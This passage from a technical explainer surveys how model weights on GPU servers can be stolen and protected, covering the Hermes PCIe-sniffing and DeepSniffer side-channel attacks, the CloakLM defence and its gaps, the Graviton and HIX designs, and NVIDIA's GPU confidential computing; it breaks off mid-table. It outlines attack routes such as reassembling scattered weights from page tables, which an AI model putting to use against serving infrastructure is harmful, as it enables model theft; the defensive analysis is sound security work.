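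The analysis looks manageable. For VGG16, the researchers' software processed about 250,000 packets a minute. At that rate, processing the 31 million packets that carry the 16 GB model's weights would take about two hours, though irrelevant packets could make the analysis take much longer.

The software has changed more than the hardware. An attacker would need a new database for the routines that language models use, and some inference systems compile routines for a specific model instead of taking them from a standard library. DeepSniffer covered seven types of layer common in image recognition, but not attention, the central operation in most language models. It describes other layers as easy to add. The attack also needs access to the GPU's memory bus, which is far harder to probe on data-centre GPUs with HBM because the memory is inside the same package as the processor.

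Most language models repeat one block of layers many times, so an attacker who identifies one block has learned much of the architecture. A well-equipped attacker could plausibly extend Hermes to a language model, but no experiment described here has done so.

Later work offers little independent confirmation. *A Systematic View of Leakage Risks in Deep Neural Network Systems* presents DeepSniffer again, but is by the same researchers. The only later run of Hermes found so far is in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which presents a defence against it. They reproduced the perfect reconstruction on a small binary image classifier. They had no analyser, so they recorded the transfers in software and generated the packets an analyser would have captured.

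### CloakLM: hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, posted in June 2026, tries to make captured weights useless without encrypting them. Software for serving language models normally stores the weights in layer order, in long unbroken stretches of GPU memory. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their 2 MB pages across GPU memory. The GPU's page tables still direct each routine to the right data, so the model runs as usual. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

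Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker is outside the serving machine's software. The attacker might be someone with a PCIe analyser, another machine in the data centre, or another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network. The researchers trust the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, and state that an attacker who can read the address mappings would defeat the defence.

CloakLM was tested on L40S data-centre GPUs with language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it cut the share of address ranges stored in contiguous memory from 91.41% to 2.38%. The tests also included an attack that tried to rebuild models from a copy of GPU memory by rearranging the contiguous pieces until the model gave a known correct output. The attack rebuilt up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time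 with it.

In the emulated Hermes attack, the random loading order alone reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in text generation from the defence once a model was running. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of the largest, and scattering the pages took another 1.5 to 3 seconds. Operators can scatter the pages again while the model runs, but doing so too often slows it down. The paper gives two figures for the safe interval, 1,000 and 1,500 passes through the model.

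The evidence for protection is weaker than these results suggest. The emulation recorded the order, size and timing of data transfers, but the original Hermes attack also used the commands that start GPU routines. The addresses in those commands link each layer to its weights, whatever order the weights are loaded in. Jain and colleagues reply that modern systems use CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of routines once and replay it, so the order is largely hidden while the model runs. The GPU must still receive that sequence at some point, and Jain and colleagues do not report testing whether an observer could capture it then.

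The memory test has a similar gap. Jain and colleagues attribute their method of copying GPU memory to *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which they describe as showing fast theft from a machine that takes no part in the victim's work. The paper's main result is a much slower attack that sends data between isolated parts of a shared GPU through a cache of address translations, at about 31 kilobits per second. At that speed, copying 16 GB would take about 48 days.

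Zhang and colleagues used a modified NVIDIA driver to copy GPU memory while studying how the GPU manages its addresses. In the copy they found the page tables of every running GPU program, which they could extract efficiently because the tables have a regular structure. CloakLM's attacker is supposed to lack this information. An attacker with a complete copy of GPU memory could probably use the page tables to put the scattered pages back in order, leaving only the order of the layers to work out. This would need testing on the L40S, since Zhang and colleagues studied older GPUs, but Jain and colleagues' search through possible arrangements was not the strongest attack available.

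CloakLM would provide little protection against a hostile host kernel that runs the workload directly. The kernel can read the original model file before CloakLM rearranges anything, and it can read the random order from the serving program's memory. The driver maintains the page tables, so an attacker who controls the driver does not have to search for them. The extra PCIe traffic does not hinder the attacker either, because the kernel can pause the program that generates it.

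## Graviton and HIX, two early designs for an untrusted operating system

Graviton and HIX, two research designs that predate CloakLM, assume that an attacker controls the GPU driver, any hypervisor, and the host's operating system, which CloakLM trusts. According to Gu and colleagues, research on confidential computing for GPUs began with systems like these. Graviton changes the GPU so that the driver cannot reach a protected program's memory. HIX moves the driver out of the operating system and changes the CPU and PCIe hardware, but leaves the GPU unmodified.

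Both designs build on SGX, an Intel CPU feature that protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. The CPU encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software, including the kernel, from accessing it. Unlike GPU-CC, neither design has to trust a guest kernel, because an enclave doesn't contain one.

### Graviton: taking the page tables away from the driver

On an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, the driver submits commands through queues called channels. The GPU's command processor fetches the commands and passes them on. The driver also writes the GPU's page tables, so a hostile driver can expose one program's memory to another. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed that the driver should still choose where data goes in GPU memory, but that only the command processor should edit the page tables of protected programs.

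The application and its CUDA software run in an enclave, or on a machine that the customer controls. They first create a "secure context", a set of GPU memory, registers and channels tied to the application's keys:

1. The application sends a public key to the GPU through the untrusted driver.
2. The command processor generates a new key for the channel and encrypts it with the application's public key.
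3. The GPU returns the encrypted channel key in a signed statement, which also gives its firmware version and whether debugging is on.
4. The application checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to its own public key, and decrypts the channel key.

The driver carries all these messages but cannot read the channel key. If it substitutes its own public key, the check in the last step fails. It also cannot pass off a fake GPU as genuine, because the signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The debugging entry is useful because researchers had used a debugger to extract PixelVault's key. Keeping the CUDA software in the enclave also stops the host from turning debugging on later.

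The application then encrypts every command with the channel key using AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. The application also uses a counter to detect whether the driver has dropped, repeated or reordered any commands.

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions to enforce ownership. The host can read and write the unprotected region. The driver can allocate space in the protected region, but the GPU's PCIe controller blocks the host from accessing its contents. Only the command processor can use the hidden region, where it stores the channel keys and a record of which context owns each page. This record takes eight bytes per 4 KB page, or 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

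When the driver asks for a new mapping, the command processor checks that no other context owns the pages, locks them, and returns a summary authenticated with the channel key. The application can use the summary to confirm that its memory is in the protected region before copying anything there. The driver cannot unmap a locked page without an authorisation code, which only the holder of the channel key can produce.

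As an exception, the driver may destroy a whole context without permission, because a program that has crashed can no longer authorise anything. The command processor erases the context's pages before anyone else can use them, so a hostile driver could use this exception to stop a job but not to read its data.

Bulk data takes a different path from commands. The application first copies a decryption routine to the GPU in plaintext and requests a digest of it from the command processor to check whether anyone altered it on the way. The application then encrypts the data with a new key and puts the ciphertext in ordinary system memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, and the routine checks and decrypts it in protected memory, using the data key it received in an encrypted command. A host kernel that copies the transfer buffer or a person with an interposer gets only ciphertext.

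Graviton leaves the data in GPU memory unencrypted. Volos and colleagues considered this safe because manufacturers had begun to put a server GPU's memory in the same package as its processor, where it is extremely hard to probe. The argument is weaker for cards with separate memory chips on the circuit board, such as those with GDDR6.

### Why Graviton's overhead is an estimate

Outside researchers could not build Graviton because the command processors in commercial GPUs are not programmable, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands on a GTX Titan Black. Each command triggered interrupts on the host, and kernel software carried it out by reading and writing GPU memory over PCIe. This was enough to estimate the design's speed, but the prototype could not have resisted a hostile kernel because the kernel performed the security checks.

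The paper reports an overhead of 33% for one neural network, 26% for a program that prices financial options and 17% for an image-recognition network that used the Cifar-10 dataset. The 17% figure assumes that the GPU has a hardware engine for decrypting commands. With software decryption, the image-recognition network was 73% slower during initialisation, 57% slower in testing (which resembles inference) and 53% slower in training. It ran many short GPU routines, and each launch took an extra 9.2 microseconds. A hardware engine would cut the decryption part of that delay from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds.

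The true overhead could be higher or lower. Emulation made some operations slower than they would be in hardware, but the prototype did not run the application in an SGX enclave, so the figures exclude any overhead the enclave would add.

Copying data was much slower than running routines. An ordinary copy of 64 MB took 11 milliseconds, and an encrypted one took 177. At that rate, the 16 GB model from the earlier examples would take more than 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. Decryption on the GPU's ordinary cores, which had no special instructions for it, took about half of the time.

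### HIX: locking the route to the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a design meant to protect GPUs without changing them. HIX moves the parts of the driver that control the GPU into a "GPU enclave", the only software allowed to access the GPU's registers and memory. Each application runs in its own enclave and sends requests to the GPU enclave.

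Moving the driver is not enough, because the kernel still configures the route between the enclave and the GPU and could change it to divert the enclave's commands to memory or a device that the attacker controls. Jang and colleagues warn that the enclave could even agree a secret key with the wrong device. HIX needs several defences because the kernel can change the route in several places.

The kernel could change the CPU's page tables so that the enclave's address for the GPU leads to ordinary memory, or so that another program can reach the GPU. To prevent this, HIX adds two instructions to SGX. The GPU enclave uses them to claim the GPU and register the correct pairs of virtual and physical addresses. The CPU stores these pairs where no software can change them. Before using a new translation for the GPU, the CPU checks that the request comes from the GPU enclave and that both addresses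 match a registered pair.

A request with the right physical address can still go to the wrong device. The kernel could change the GPU's BAR and give its old address range to another device, or reprogram a switch so that the packets take a different branch. HIX prevents both with MMIO lockdown. The CPU's configuration writes pass through the root complex, which can identify the device and register each one targets. Once the GPU enclave has claimed the GPU, the root complex discards any write that would change the address map or routing between itself and the GPU.

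The kernel could set up a false route before the lockdown, so the GPU enclave also checks the locked settings as it starts. It gets the hardware details from the root complex, which stops the kernel from presenting a GPU emulated in software. The enclave then checks the GPU's BIOS (its built-in start-up software) and resets the card to remove any hostile code.

The kernel can also redirect DMA by changing the IOMMU's mappings. HIX leaves these mappings unlocked, but encrypts the data and adds a code that reveals tampering. The kernel can therefore divert a transfer, but cannot read the data or alter it unnoticed. The application's enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU share a key. The application encrypts the data once, and the GPU copies the ciphertext directly from shared memory and decrypts it with a routine on its own cores.

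If the kernel kills the GPU enclave, the hardware still records that enclave as the GPU's owner. No program can use the GPU until someone shuts down and restarts the machine, which clears the GPU's memory. The lockdown also interferes with how PCIe software normally finds the size of a BAR window, by writing all ones to the BAR. Jang and colleagues suggest that the root complex could allow this write as an exception.

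HIX also needed emulation, because it changes the CPU and the root complex. The prototype ran in a VM with a real GTX 580, and the virtualisation software emulated the new hardware. On nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks, HIX was 26.8% slower on average than the same open-source GPU software without protection. The worst case, a path-finding program that sends 256 MB to the GPU, was 154% slower. Three programs with small workloads ran faster under HIX, two of them in about half the time, because HIX initialised them faster.

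HIX's overhead, like Graviton's, depends heavily on how much data moves. Multiplying two large matrices took 6.3% longer under HIX, while adding matrices of the same size took more than twice as long, because addition needs far less computation for the same amount of data. Neither study tested a language model, but loading the weights would probably slow down more than generating text, which moves far less data. HIX also requires all of a routine's data to be in GPU memory before the routine starts, so the GPU can't fetch offloaded weights on demand.

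### What each design would stop

The threat models differ most on physical access. Graviton's allows the attacker to tap the PCIe link and the host's memory bus, but not to open the CPU or GPU package. HIX's excludes physical attacks on PCIe and on GPU memory.

| Attack | Graviton | HIX |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel reads the transfer buffers | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext |
| Kernel reads GPU memory through a BAR window | The GPU refuses access to protected memory | The CPU refuses access to all software except the GPU enclave |
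| Kernel changes BARs or PCIe routing | Can divert ciphertext or stop the job | The root complex discards the change |
| Interposer records packets | Gets encrypted commands and data | Can read commands, but bulk data remains encrypted |
| Interposer injects packets | The GPU rejects forged commands and reads of protected memory | May control the GPU or read its memory |

Graviton does not need to lock the PCIe routing, because a kernel that diverts packets during setup cannot produce a valid GPU signature, and one that diverts them later gets only ciphertext. HIX works with GPUs that cannot prove their identity this way, so it must ensure that packets reach the right card. It also sends commands to the GPU unencrypted and relies on the CPU and root complex to keep other software away from them. Those checks do not stop an interposer on the PCIe link from reading the commands.

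HIX may also be exposed to attacks through other devices, because its address checks apply only to requests from the CPU. A hostile kernel could tell a network card to read GPU memory directly. Jang and colleagues say that peer-to-peer transfers are not available with a protected GPU, but they do not describe a check that would block them. In Graviton, the GPU guards the protected region, so the same check should apply whichever device sends the request.

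An application using Graviton on an untrusted server needs a CPU enclave for its keys and for its data before encryption, because the kernel could otherwise read both from system memory. Wang and Oswald describe Graviton as avoiding the need for a CPU enclave, but this is true only of the protection inside the GPU.

Neither design tries to prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of GPU work, which DeepSniffer exploited. Graviton's untrusted driver, for example, still allocates memory, so it learns how much each program uses. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticised the proposals for protected GPU execution for leaving side channels open, and demonstrated an attack to show how serious the problem was.

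### Similar ideas in commercial GPUs

Both designs required manufacturers to change their chips. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected that such changes take a long time to reach production systems, and proposed Honeycomb, a software alternative that analyses GPU programs before they run to confirm that they will stay within their own memory. Wang and Oswald explain that Honeycomb also places two security monitors between applications and an AMD GPU, so it does not have to trust the GPU driver.

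Manufacturers were already adding some of these protections to their hardware. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes encrypted transfers between the GPU driver and a small processor on NVIDIA's A100. Two of Graviton's three designers worked at Microsoft Research.

NVIDIA's GPU-CC, which arrived with the H100, resembles Graviton more than HIX. It blocks the host from accessing part of GPU memory, gives each GPU a built-in identity, and encrypts commands and data with session keys. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM, so it relies on the physical package to protect the data there, as Graviton does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.

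Like HIX, GPU-CC runs the driver in a protected environment on the CPU. NVIDIA uses a confidential VM instead of an enclave, so existing CUDA programs run without changes. TDISP also locks a device's configuration while protected software uses it, as HIX does, but makes the device itself responsible for the lock.

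## How NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt PCIe traffic

Under GPU-CC, the host kernel still carries all messages between a confidential VM and its GPU, but it should not be able to read them because the VM and GPU encrypt them with shared keys. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with this protection, and the newer Blackwell generation also has it.

### What the customer has to trust

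NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may control the host kernel, the hypervisor, the machine's firmware and the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues add other attacks on the GPU, including replacing its firmware, moving the GPU from one VM to another and pulling it out of its slot. The attacker might also use the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard used to manage a server remotely. According to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU blocks the BMC from every path to customers' data and gives it only basic information about the card's health.

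The threat model also covers interposers on the PCIe link and memory bus, but not denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks on the chip.

The customer has to trust everything inside the confidential VM, including the guest kernel, NVIDIA's driver and the CUDA software. The driver holds the keys, so an attacker who breaks into the guest kernel can decrypt the traffic. The customer also relies on the CPU to isolate the VM, using Intel's TDX or SEV-SNP, a stronger form of AMD's SEV. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in both. Fixing such flaws takes updates to the CPU's firmware and microcode.

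The customer must trust NVIDIA's firmware too. It runs on several small processors in the GPU, and the driver first loads some of it into ordinary system memory, where a hostile host could alter it. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running the firmware, so an attacker can't substitute altered microcode the way researchers did on an older card in 2017. A host might still try to load an old version that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. NVIDIA includes such rollback attacks in its threat model, and the customer can check the version in the GPU's attestation report.

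The host administrator turns GPU-CC on and off through a setting stored on the card. A change takes effect only after a GPU reset, which clears the card's memory, so the host cannot use the setting to expose data already there. But the host could give the VM a GPU with GPU-CC off, and the customer needs the attestation report to detect this.

### One session and 44 keys

The VM and the GPU have to agree on keys over a connection that the host controls. NVIDIA's driver in the guest kernel negotiates them with the GPU's system processor, which initialises the card and manages its resources. The two use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol for authenticating a device and agreeing on session keys with it.

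The driver and the GPU use Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, the driver generates a secret number *a* and the GPU generates a secret number *b*. They exchange the values *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, calculated from a public number *g* in a form of arithmetic that makes it very hard to recover the exponents. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number, and both get *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. A host that sees both messages cannot feasibly calculate this result. The host could try to impersonate each side to the other, so the VM must also verify that it is exchanging values with a genuine GPU.

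The exchange produces a master secret, from which the driver and the GPU derive all their other keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| Security processor | Data and commands from CUDA (2) and from kernel drivers (2), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
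| Copy engines | Bulk transfers to and from the GPU | 32 |

The copy engines are hardware units that move data by DMA. The H100 has eight of them for secure transfers, and each has four keys. Two of the keys are for CUDA, which runs as part of an ordinary program, and two are for the kernel drivers. Within each pair, one key protects data going to the GPU and the other protects data coming back.

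Using a different key for each direction prevents the host from sending one of the GPU's own messages back to it as if it came from the VM. Separating CUDA's keys from the drivers' keys limits the damage if a program leaks its keys. This separation does not help against an attacker in the guest kernel, because the driver there supplies both sets of keys.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the system destroys the session keys when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. Gu and colleagues describe a reset in which the GPU also wipes its memory before the host regains access to it, so seizing the card partway through a job should not reveal the model.

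### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

Suppose the VM is loading the 16 GB model from the earlier examples. Each block of weights takes the following route:

1. The VM reads the block from an encrypted drive or a secure network connection and decrypts it in its private memory.
2. CUDA encrypts the block again, using the inbound key of one of the copy engines, and calculates an authentication tag, a short code that reveals tampering.
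3. CUDA puts the ciphertext and the tag in the staging buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe by DMA.
5. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the block into protected GPU memory. If the tag is wrong, the transfer fails with an error.

A hostile host kernel can copy the staging buffer as easily as it could copy the transfer buffers on an unprotected server, but it gets only ciphertext. A person with an interposer also gets only ciphertext, because the data is encrypted before it reaches the link.

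The evidence for this route is good but incomplete. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so Gu and colleagues could add code to trace the drivers' behavior. Because much of CUDA is closed-source, they recorded which keys it requested and when it called OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and inferred the rest. Their account agrees with NVIDIA's white paper, but they list the security of CUDA's own transfers as unknown.

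### How AES-GCM protects the data

GPU-CC encrypts the blocks with AES-GCM, the method that Graviton also used, and 256-bit keys. AES-GCM uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data by XOR, an operation that flips each data bit wherever the stream has a 1. For data *P*, key *K* and an initialization vector *IV*, the ciphertext is:

*C* = *P* ⊕ stream(*K*, *IV*)

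The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again to recover the data. The initialization vector is a 96-bit number that does not need to be secret but must be different for every message under the same key. If two messages used the same key and vector, their streams would be identical, and an attacker could cancel them out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Anyone who knew or guessed one of the messages could then calculate the other. That would be a serious weakness for a GPU server, because some of the data crossing the link is predictable and an attacker might already have the public model that the secret one was based on.

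The sender and the receiver avoid this by increasing the vector after each message. This also defeats replay attacks, in which the host saves an encrypted message and resends it later. The GPU keeps its own count rather than accepting a vector chosen by the sender, so it checks an old message against a new vector and the tag does not match. For the same reason, the host can't reorder messages.

Gu and colleagues found that several channels can share a copy engine's keys, although each channel keeps its own counter. Channels that share a key must therefore never use the same initialization vector. A common solution is to reserve part of the vector for a channel number and use the remaining bits as the counter.

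That would also explain why NVIDIA (2025) warns, in the August 2025 release notes for its confidential-computing software, that an application can crash when it runs out of vectors. If all 96 bits counted messages, a server sending a billion messages a second would take about 2.5 trillion years to use them up, but a smaller counter could run out during ordinary use.

Replacing the keys resets the count. The same release notes recommend replacing them often, but NVIDIA did not yet support this feature on Blackwell, or on Hopper when a VM used eight GPUs together. In the eight-GPU case, operators had to shut down the VM and start it again to get new keys.

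According to the notes, someone with full control of the host could also collect ciphertext and try to break it. The attacker's chances increase with the amount of data encrypted under one key, which is another reason to replace keys. The risk is theoretical, and NVIDIA does not report that anyone has broken the encryption.

### How the output returns

After the model produces an answer, a copy engine encrypts it with its outbound key while moving it from protected GPU memory to the staging buffer. According to an earlier white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the GPU then notifies the VM that the data is ready. The VM copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts it. Software in the VM turns the tokens back into text and encrypts the text to send over the network to the user.

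The hardware also restricts how data can leave the GPU. Once the processors that run the model have started using protected memory, they cannot write to ordinary system memory, and any attempt causes a fault. Only a copy engine can move data from protected to unprotected memory, and it encrypts all of that data. A faulty GPU program therefore cannot expose the weights by writing them to the wrong address.

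The host can still observe when transfers take place and how large they are, along with some of the control data around them.

### Encrypting the commands

Encryption needs to cover the GPU's commands as well as the weights, because the Hermes attack used the commands to work out which routine used which data. An ordinary GPU reads its commands from system memory in plaintext, and the CPU also writes some small items, such as a routine's settings, directly to the GPU through a BAR window.

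The GPU needs instructions for decrypting its first batch of encrypted commands, and the host could tamper with those instructions. Gu and colleagues traced NVIDIA's solution to this problem in the open-source driver for Unified Memory.

The driver first sends fixed set-up commands to the GPU's security processor. These commands contain no secrets, so the driver signs them with a session key but does not encrypt them. The security processor checks the signature and uses the commands to create 16 launch channels in protected GPU memory. Each channel has a permanent instruction to fetch and decrypt the next launch command. That command decrypts a batch of work, passes it to a copy engine and prepares the channel for the next batch. From then on, the driver only has to put encrypted commands in the staging buffer.

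These channels handle memory management, such as copying pages of data or updating the GPU's page tables. CUDA's closed-source software submits the model's own routines separately. Gu and colleagues expect CUDA to encrypt the routines' machine code, settings and launch commands in a similar way. If so, an attacker with a PCIe analyser could no longer identify the model's layers as Hermes did, by matching the code against a database of known layers.

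### The firewall around registers and memory

GPU-CC's firewall stops the host from reading the decrypted weights through a BAR. Most of the card's memory is protected, and only a small part remains open to the host. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's registers, which the host could otherwise use to change the card's settings.

Gu and colleagues tested the register protection by acting as a hostile host. They read an H100's entire 16 MB register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, first with GPU-CC off and then on.

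| What the read returned | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields returning a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Most of the error codes also disappeared, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a zero comes from a protected register or an unused address.

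NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but it has not published a description of each one. Gu and colleagues therefore could not say whether all 1,042 fields were harmless, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host could change.

GPU-CC also blocks some of the other ways to observe a GPU on an ordinary server. NVIDIA's release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with GPU-CC, so a hostile kernel can't use that feature to read GPU memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, GPU-CC disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and the performance counters that DeepSniffer relied on.

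Developers sometimes need those counters to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA provides a development mode that turns them back on while keeping the encryption. A host could try to start the GPU in this mode to spy on a customer. According to the release notes, attestation will then fail, but the GPU will already accept work, so the customer has to check attestation before sending any data.

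### Several GPUs in one VM

Large language models often need more memory than one GPU has, so operators split them across several. GPUs in the same server usually exchange data over NVLink, a faster connection than PCIe, with chips called NVSwitches directing the traffic. PCIe encryption does not protect data sent over NVLink.

The first releases of GPU-CC allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, all of which must belong to the same confidential VM. This mode encrypts PCIe traffic through a staging buffer but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA says in its announcement that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

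Each GPU typically receives its share of the weights over PCIe and exchanges intermediate results with the other GPUs over NVLink as it processes a prompt. An attacker who reads NVLink traffic might therefore learn more about users' conversations than about the weights. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who can intercept NVLink's links or switches could read or alter this traffic.

A hostile host kernel should not be able to read NVLink traffic, because the VM controls both the GPUs and the switches, and attestation in this mode covers the configuration of both. The greater risk is from someone with physical access. Tapping NVLink would probably be harder than fitting an analyser into a PCIe slot, but the traffic is unencrypted, so a successful tap would expose it.

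### What Blackwell changed in released software

Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic. This hardware runs at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The software to use it arrived later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per VM.

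More recent documentation supports the feature at least in part. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a later product, which runs AI software packages called containers inside confidential VMs, list multi-GPU support for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, provided that all the GPUs on the server are assigned to a single VM. The notes do not mention NVLink encryption. In the forum thread, a user reports running eight B200s with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. This is useful evidence that the feature works in practice, although the user does not say how they checked the encryption.

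| Configuration | GPUs in one confidential VM | PCIe traffic | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to the white paper |

The route over PCIe has changed much less. NVIDIA designed Blackwell to support encryption in the PCIe hardware, which could remove the need for a staging buffer. But Gu and colleagues report, from the notes for driver 590, that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only the staging buffer. A customer who moved from an H100 to a B200 with that driver would therefore gain encrypted NVLink but not direct transfers to the VM's private memory.

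Blackwell also brought GPU-CC to a card with separate memory chips, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. The GPU's package does not protect these chips, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the card encrypts the traffic between them and the GPU.

NVIDIA intends its next generation of GPUs to extend the protection beyond a single server. Its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs connected by NVLink.

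### What the encryption costs

GPU-CC has almost no effect on calculations whose data is already in GPU memory, because the GPU works on plaintext there. On a B300, another Blackwell data-centre GPU, Yin and Wang (2026) found that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 0.998 times its normal speed with GPU-CC on. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a summary by the researchers' company, reports that a sequence of 96,000 multiplications ran at 1.0012 times normal speed. Differences this small could easily be noise.

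The overhead was considerably larger for a complete language-model service. Yin and Wang found that such a service lost 13 to 27% of its throughput on a system that combined GPU-CC with Intel's TDX. Restoring a KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that a model keeps for a conversation, could take more than twice as long. A server may move this cache to system memory while the user is away.

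The researchers traced most of the loss to the connection between the VM and the GPU. Each transfer takes a fixed amount of time to set up, so many small transfers are slower than a few large ones. CUDA programs can normally run several transfers at once and do other work in the meantime, but under GPU-CC, transfers from the same program ran one at a time, and the program often had to wait for them to finish.

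Making the GPU wait for transfers can reduce throughput even if the transfers are no slower. Suppose a batch of tokens takes 20 milliseconds of computation and 5 milliseconds of transfers. If the two overlap completely, each batch takes 20 milliseconds. If the GPU has to wait for the transfers, each batch takes 25 milliseconds, and throughput falls by 20%.

Encryption can also slow the transfers. On early H100 systems, the CPU's encryption speed limited transfers to about 4 GB/s, compared with about 63 GB/s for an ordinary PCIe 5.0 link. At 4 GB/s, loading the 16 GB model takes four seconds instead of a quarter of a second, which is a minor delay if it happens once.

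The slowdown is much worse with offloading. In the earlier example, with half of the model in system memory, the limit falls from about eight tokens per second to one every two seconds. An operator using GPU-CC therefore has a strong reason to keep the whole model in GPU memory.

NVIDIA's own results are more favourable. In a 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter language model, on a B300 server with the inference software SGLang. The prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long, and the answers were 1,024 tokens long. The company reports minimal loss of throughput and extra time per token once the service was running steadily.

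These results do not necessarily contradict Yin and Wang's. Measurements of steady running exclude model loading, and NVIDIA's test used a version of SGLang improved to send fewer separate commands to the GPU. Each command takes longer under GPU-CC, so sending fewer reduces the slowdown. Both sets of results come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, so independent tests would be valuable.

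Public measurements of confidential GPU performance are still scarce. Verma and Drean (2026) write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that almost all earlier ones were of single Hopper GPUs. They published benchmarks for both Hopper and Blackwell, but they work for a company that sells confidential AI services.

The gentic news article *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* gives a far less favourable result, reporting that a cloud company found Qwen3.5-397B ran 61% slower on SGLang with GPU-CC on Blackwell. The article attributes the slowdown to the lack of NVLink multicast, which lets a GPU send the same data to several others at once. It is a second-hand account of a bug report and gives few details of the test, so it is weak evidence for the size of the slowdown.

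The explanation is plausible, since GPUs constantly exchange data when a model is divided among them. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes also list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. But the article gives no evidence for its further claim that software cannot fix the problem on Blackwell. NVIDIA's much better result with the same model and inference software suggests that a 61% loss is not inevitable.

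## What a hostile host can still see on an H100

GPU-CC hides the contents of the traffic, but the traffic still passes through memory that the host supplies. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied what remains exposed there (first posted July 2025, presented at MLSys 2026). They found that a host can read, and in places alter, information that the VM and the GPU use to coordinate. They did not recover any weights, prompts or keys.

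### How the researchers tested it

The test server had eight H100s and two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP turned on. GPU-CC on this machine did not yet support several GPUs in one VM, so each of the two confidential VMs had a single GPU. One VM used version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and the other used version 570. NVIDIA has since released newer drivers, so some details may have changed.

The researchers took most of their measurements inside the VM by tracing NVIDIA's drivers and CUDA's calls to OpenSSL. A hostile host could not do this, so their logs contain more than a host could read. For the commands sent to the GPU's system processor, they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, which shows directly what the host can see.

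Gu and colleagues could not look inside the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA. They worked out what the GPU's internal processors do from the messages that the drivers exchange with them, and checked the results against NVIDIA's patents. The sources did not always agree. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents differed on which processor handles attestation and switches on GPU-CC. Gu and colleagues point out that this does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

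### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

The researchers identified six paths by which data passes between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What encryption covers | What the host can see or alter | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
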